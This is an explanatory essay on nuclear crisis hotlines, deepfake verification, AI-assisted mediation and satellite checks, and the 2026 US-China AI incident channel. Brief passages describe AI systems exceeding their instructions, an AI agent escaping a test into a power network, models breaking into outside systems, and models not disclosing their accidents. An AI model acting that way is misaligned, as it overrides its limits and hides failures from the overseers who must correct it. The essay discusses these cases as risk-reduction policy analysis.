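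The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Some pairs have no direct line between their leaders or armed forces, and no hotline connects more than two nuclear-armed states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. Israel does not even have diplomatic relations with Pakistan or North Korea. The institute's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) covers only publicly known lines, so outsiders cannot list every gap with confidence.

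A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls. But in May 2025, India and Pakistan used the hotline between their directors of military operations to agree to end four days of fighting.

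### A hotline built to survive a war

Since 2019, the Institute for Security and Technology has been developing a hotline for all nuclear-armed states. In its design, called CATALINK, a leader types a text message on a simple device, the Puck. A second device, the Broker, routes the message. If ordinary networks have failed, the Broker can use a global mesh network, in which many stations relay messages over several wavelengths and can bypass damaged ones.

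Each state would build its own devices from the published design, using parts from suppliers it trusts. A leader could write to one counterpart or several, and nobody else could read the message. Two governments would have to exchange encryption keys in person before their leaders could write to each other, so they would need to prepare before a crisis, when they might see little need to.

The code is short so that governments can understand every line and the developers can prove mathematically that it works as intended. Nobody can inspect a large language model in this way, so a simple fixed-rule program is a better choice than AI for the basic job of carrying a message.

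CATALINK's public code has exchanged a few messages, but n2vi writes in *hotline*, the repository that holds the code, that it is "a long way from a product". The European Leadership Network considers the project ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. These judgements are compatible, since a government can evaluate a prototype. The developers still plan to invite teams from around the world to try to break into the system.

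The larger obstacle is political. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) states that a global hotline needs the support of most nuclear-armed states, but it names none that has signed up. Switzerland and Germany support the project with money and diplomacy, but neither has nuclear weapons. Rivals would also have to own, pay for and repair the mesh network together. Two or three states could start without the others, which is probably more realistic.

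The Puck is meant to deliver a text within minutes, which is fast enough for a crisis that lasts for days. But Blair estimates that a president facing a missile attack has about seven minutes to decide, and sending Moscow a question and getting a translated reply could take all of that time.

### How a fake video could mislead a government

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording, usually made with AI. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, one appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another appeared to show President Putin announcing a general mobilisation. Erin Dumbacher describes both in an analysis for Foreign Affairs, which Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian.

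Neither fake was aimed at a nuclear decision, but Dumbacher explains how a fake could affect one. American officials trying to confirm a possible attack may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media as well as satellite data. Suppose Russia began a missile exercise during a tense week, and a fake video then appeared of Putin announcing strikes on NATO. An analyst could take the video as confirmation that the launches were an attack. The president might also see it directly. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump comes across deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

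Deepfakes can also make people doubt the truth. If a leader broadcast a genuine offer to stop fighting, the other side might dismiss it as a forgery.

One response is to train a classifier to spot fakes. Suppose it caught 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos. If one video in 100 were fake, only about 16% of the flagged videos would be fake, because genuine videos far outnumber fakes. Most missile alarms are false for the same reason. A forger could also try 50 different fakes. If each had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92%.

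A digital signature avoids this contest because it identifies genuine messages instead of looking for flaws in false ones. In one common method, RSA, the sender has a secret number d and gives the recipient two public numbers, n and e. The sender's device reduces the message to another number, the digest h, which changes if anyone alters a character. It then calculates the signature s:

s = the remainder when hᵈ is divided by n.

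The recipient's device computes the digest of the message it received and checks that this digest equals the remainder when sᵉ is divided by n.

With n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and a digest of 4, the signature is 16. The recipient cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and is left with 4, which matches the digest. If a forger changed the message and its digest became 5, the check would fail. Anyone could work out the secret number, d, in this tiny example, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

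The recipient must also be sure that the public numbers came from Moscow. Exchanging keys in person, as CATALINK requires, solves that problem. Governments could then forbid staff to treat an unsigned video as a message from a foreign leader, however convincing it looks. Dumbacher similarly proposes that participants in critical national security conferences consider only verified, unaltered data.

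Signatures have limits too. Most genuine speeches carry none, so a missing signature on a public video is weak evidence of forgery. Someone could steal the secret number, and a general who had overthrown the leader could use the leader's device. In 1962, signatures could have shown that both letters came from the Kremlin, but Kennedy's advisers would still have been unsure who was in charge there.

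### Help for translators and mediators

AI translation could give a leader a rough version of a message within seconds. Staff would still need to check it, because a small mistake could matter a great deal. "We will respond if you attack" and "we will respond when you attack" differ by one word, but only the second implies that an attack is expected. It would be sensible to have two separate systems translate the message and a human translator concentrate on the passages where they differ, although this would miss any mistake both systems made.

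Language models could also help mediators, who according to CSIS struggle with too much information, scattered data and little time. CSIS researchers are exploring tools that organise large sets of documents and map who is involved in a dispute and what they disagree about. In a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, such a tool might compare two contradictory letters, list the demands that appear in both and draft replies that accept one offer without rejecting the other. Kennedy's team did roughly this without such a tool. He publicly accepted the terms in the first letter, and his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed.

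CSIS describes what these tools might do but gives no figures for how well they do it. The closest measured result comes from an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain discussed divisive questions in domestic politics, and a language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage was modest, and the participants had no armies, secret aims or reason to bluff.

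A useful trial would give some experienced negotiators the tool and others only the documents, and compare how many workable proposals each group found and how many errors each made about the other side's position. The trial would also have to test whether the tool keeps information confidential, because a mediator often knows the lowest offer that each side would accept, and a leak could end the talks. Rival governments might not trust a model built by each other's companies, so a mediator might need one that runs on the mediator's own computers.

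### When is a message worth believing?

A government that is about to attack has a strong incentive to send a reassuring message first, and a faster hotline would not help the recipient tell whether the message was true. On 15 February 2022, Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base. Western governments saw no sign of a withdrawal, and Russia invaded nine days later.

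The arithmetic used earlier for missile alarms also applies here:

odds of peaceful intent after a message = odds before × (chance that a peaceful state sends it ÷ chance that an attacker sends it).

If both kinds of state would certainly send the message "we do not intend to attack", the ratio is 1 and the message should change nobody's mind. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Suppose instead that the other state drives its mobile missiles back to base and parks them in the open. Perhaps 80% of peaceful states would do that, but only 10% of those planning an attack, because it would expose the missiles they were about to use. The ratio would be 8. A leader who had put the chance of an attack at 20% should lower it to about 3%.

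A claim is therefore credible if a liar would lose something by making it or if the recipient can check it. Soviet observers could check Johnson's message about the *Liberty* by following the aircraft and seeing whether they did anything other than what he had said. A hotline is most useful when it carries details that can be checked, such as which units will move, where and by what time.

Miller acknowledges that states can misuse hotlines and send threats over them, but considers them "an insurance policy worth having". That seems right, because hotlines cost little and a leader who wants to back down needs a way to tell the other side.

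### Checking claims from space

Satellite images can often show whether a government is keeping its promises about forces that are visible from above. AI makes it practical to examine far more images. A program lines up two pictures of the same place and marks the differences, which a classifier labels as trucks, aircraft or new buildings. An analyst then checks the ones that matter. Dumbacher, who opposes using AI for nuclear early warning, accepts it for tasks such as comparing the bombers parked at an airfield from one day to the next.

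Frequent checks can reveal things that a single image would miss. Suppose a state is hiding a forbidden missile launcher. Each day, a satellite has a 10% chance of photographing it, and software recognises it in 90% of those images. If each day is independent, the chance of finding the launcher within 30 days is about 94%. But if the software also examined 1,000 harmless trucks a day and mislabelled one in 1,000, it would produce about 30 false alarms in that time. An accusation based on a false alarm could start a dispute, so people would have to review the alarms. A cheating state would also know when satellites were due overhead and could keep the launcher indoors at those times.

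Satellite images can help to count silos, bombers and submarines in port, and to check whether troops have left a border. They cannot reveal whether a computer has the authority to launch a missile. They also cannot reveal how many warheads are inside it, so they are a poor substitute for inspectors when a treaty limits warheads. This matters more now that New START, with its on-site inspections, has expired.

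Governments can make their weapons easier to count. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, either side could ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open so that its satellites could count them. A future agreement could use the same method, and each side could run its own software on the same images and compare the results. If the results differed, experts could look at the image together without revealing a secret source.

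Governments could make the images less useful to an attacker hunting mobile missiles by limiting the checks to agreed sites and delaying the images' release. A one-day delay would hardly matter for counting bombers, but it could make the system useless for checking whether an attack had stopped.

### The AI channel between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ little except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

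Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said either government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. More specific ideas discussed before the summit included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about autonomous actions that the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. The published agreement does not mention either kind of warning.

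In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The arrangement does not limit either country's AI, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

Little is known about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The Chinese account in Global Times of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later doesn't give these details either.

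These details will decide whether the channel is useful. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The two governments have already had trouble matching their officials at AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

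The word "AI" may also exclude dangerous failures. A faulty chip caused the American false alarms of June 1980, and the two governments might not classify a similar fault today as an AI incident, though the work on military crisis communications might cover it. A better threshold would be whether the other side could mistake the event for an attack, whatever kind of software was involved.

### Would a government admit that its system had gone wrong?

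Sisson, at the Brookings Institution, and Jiang, at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed safeguards for this problem shortly before the September summit. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control, and the country it attacked might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for such incidents, so that officials could say an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

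The table gives some hypothetical warnings.

| Warning | What the recipient could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "One of our AI agents has escaped from a test and may be in your power company's network. Here is how to recognise and block it." | Whether the instructions work | Whether the escape was an accident |
| "We have lost control of a drone that is heading for your coast. It is unarmed." | Its course, by radar | Whether it is unarmed |
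| "Our warning system has raised a false alarm. Some of our bombers have started their engines, but none will take off." | Whether any take off | Whether the alarm was really false |

A government cannot send such a warning if it does not know about the incident. Al-Sayed points out that the American and Soviet governments controlled their own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. Some recent cases of AI models breaking into outside systems became known only because the companies reported them. She argues that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres would be pointless without regulation of AI companies. She is right about commercial models, but the channel could still be useful for incidents involving military systems, which a government can monitor itself.

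Even a government that knows it has caused an accident may prefer not to warn its rival. A warning could reveal a secret weapon or a weakness that the rival could exploit, or amount to admitting responsibility for the damage. If the victim has not noticed the damage, officials may hope that it never will. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. A cyberattack may leave much less evidence of its origin, which makes silence more tempting. Payne's models also did not disclose their accidents, though they were playing to win.

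Chernobyl also led governments to negotiate an international convention that year on early notification of nuclear accidents. The United States and China could similarly make it easier to report incidents honestly by agreeing that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and that the first message need not explain the cause. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Regular small notices would also give the staff practice and make the arrival of a message on the line less alarming.

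A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a rogue system for an attack it had ordered. The victim could test this claim by asking for something a deliberate attacker would not want to give up, such as the means to shut the system down.
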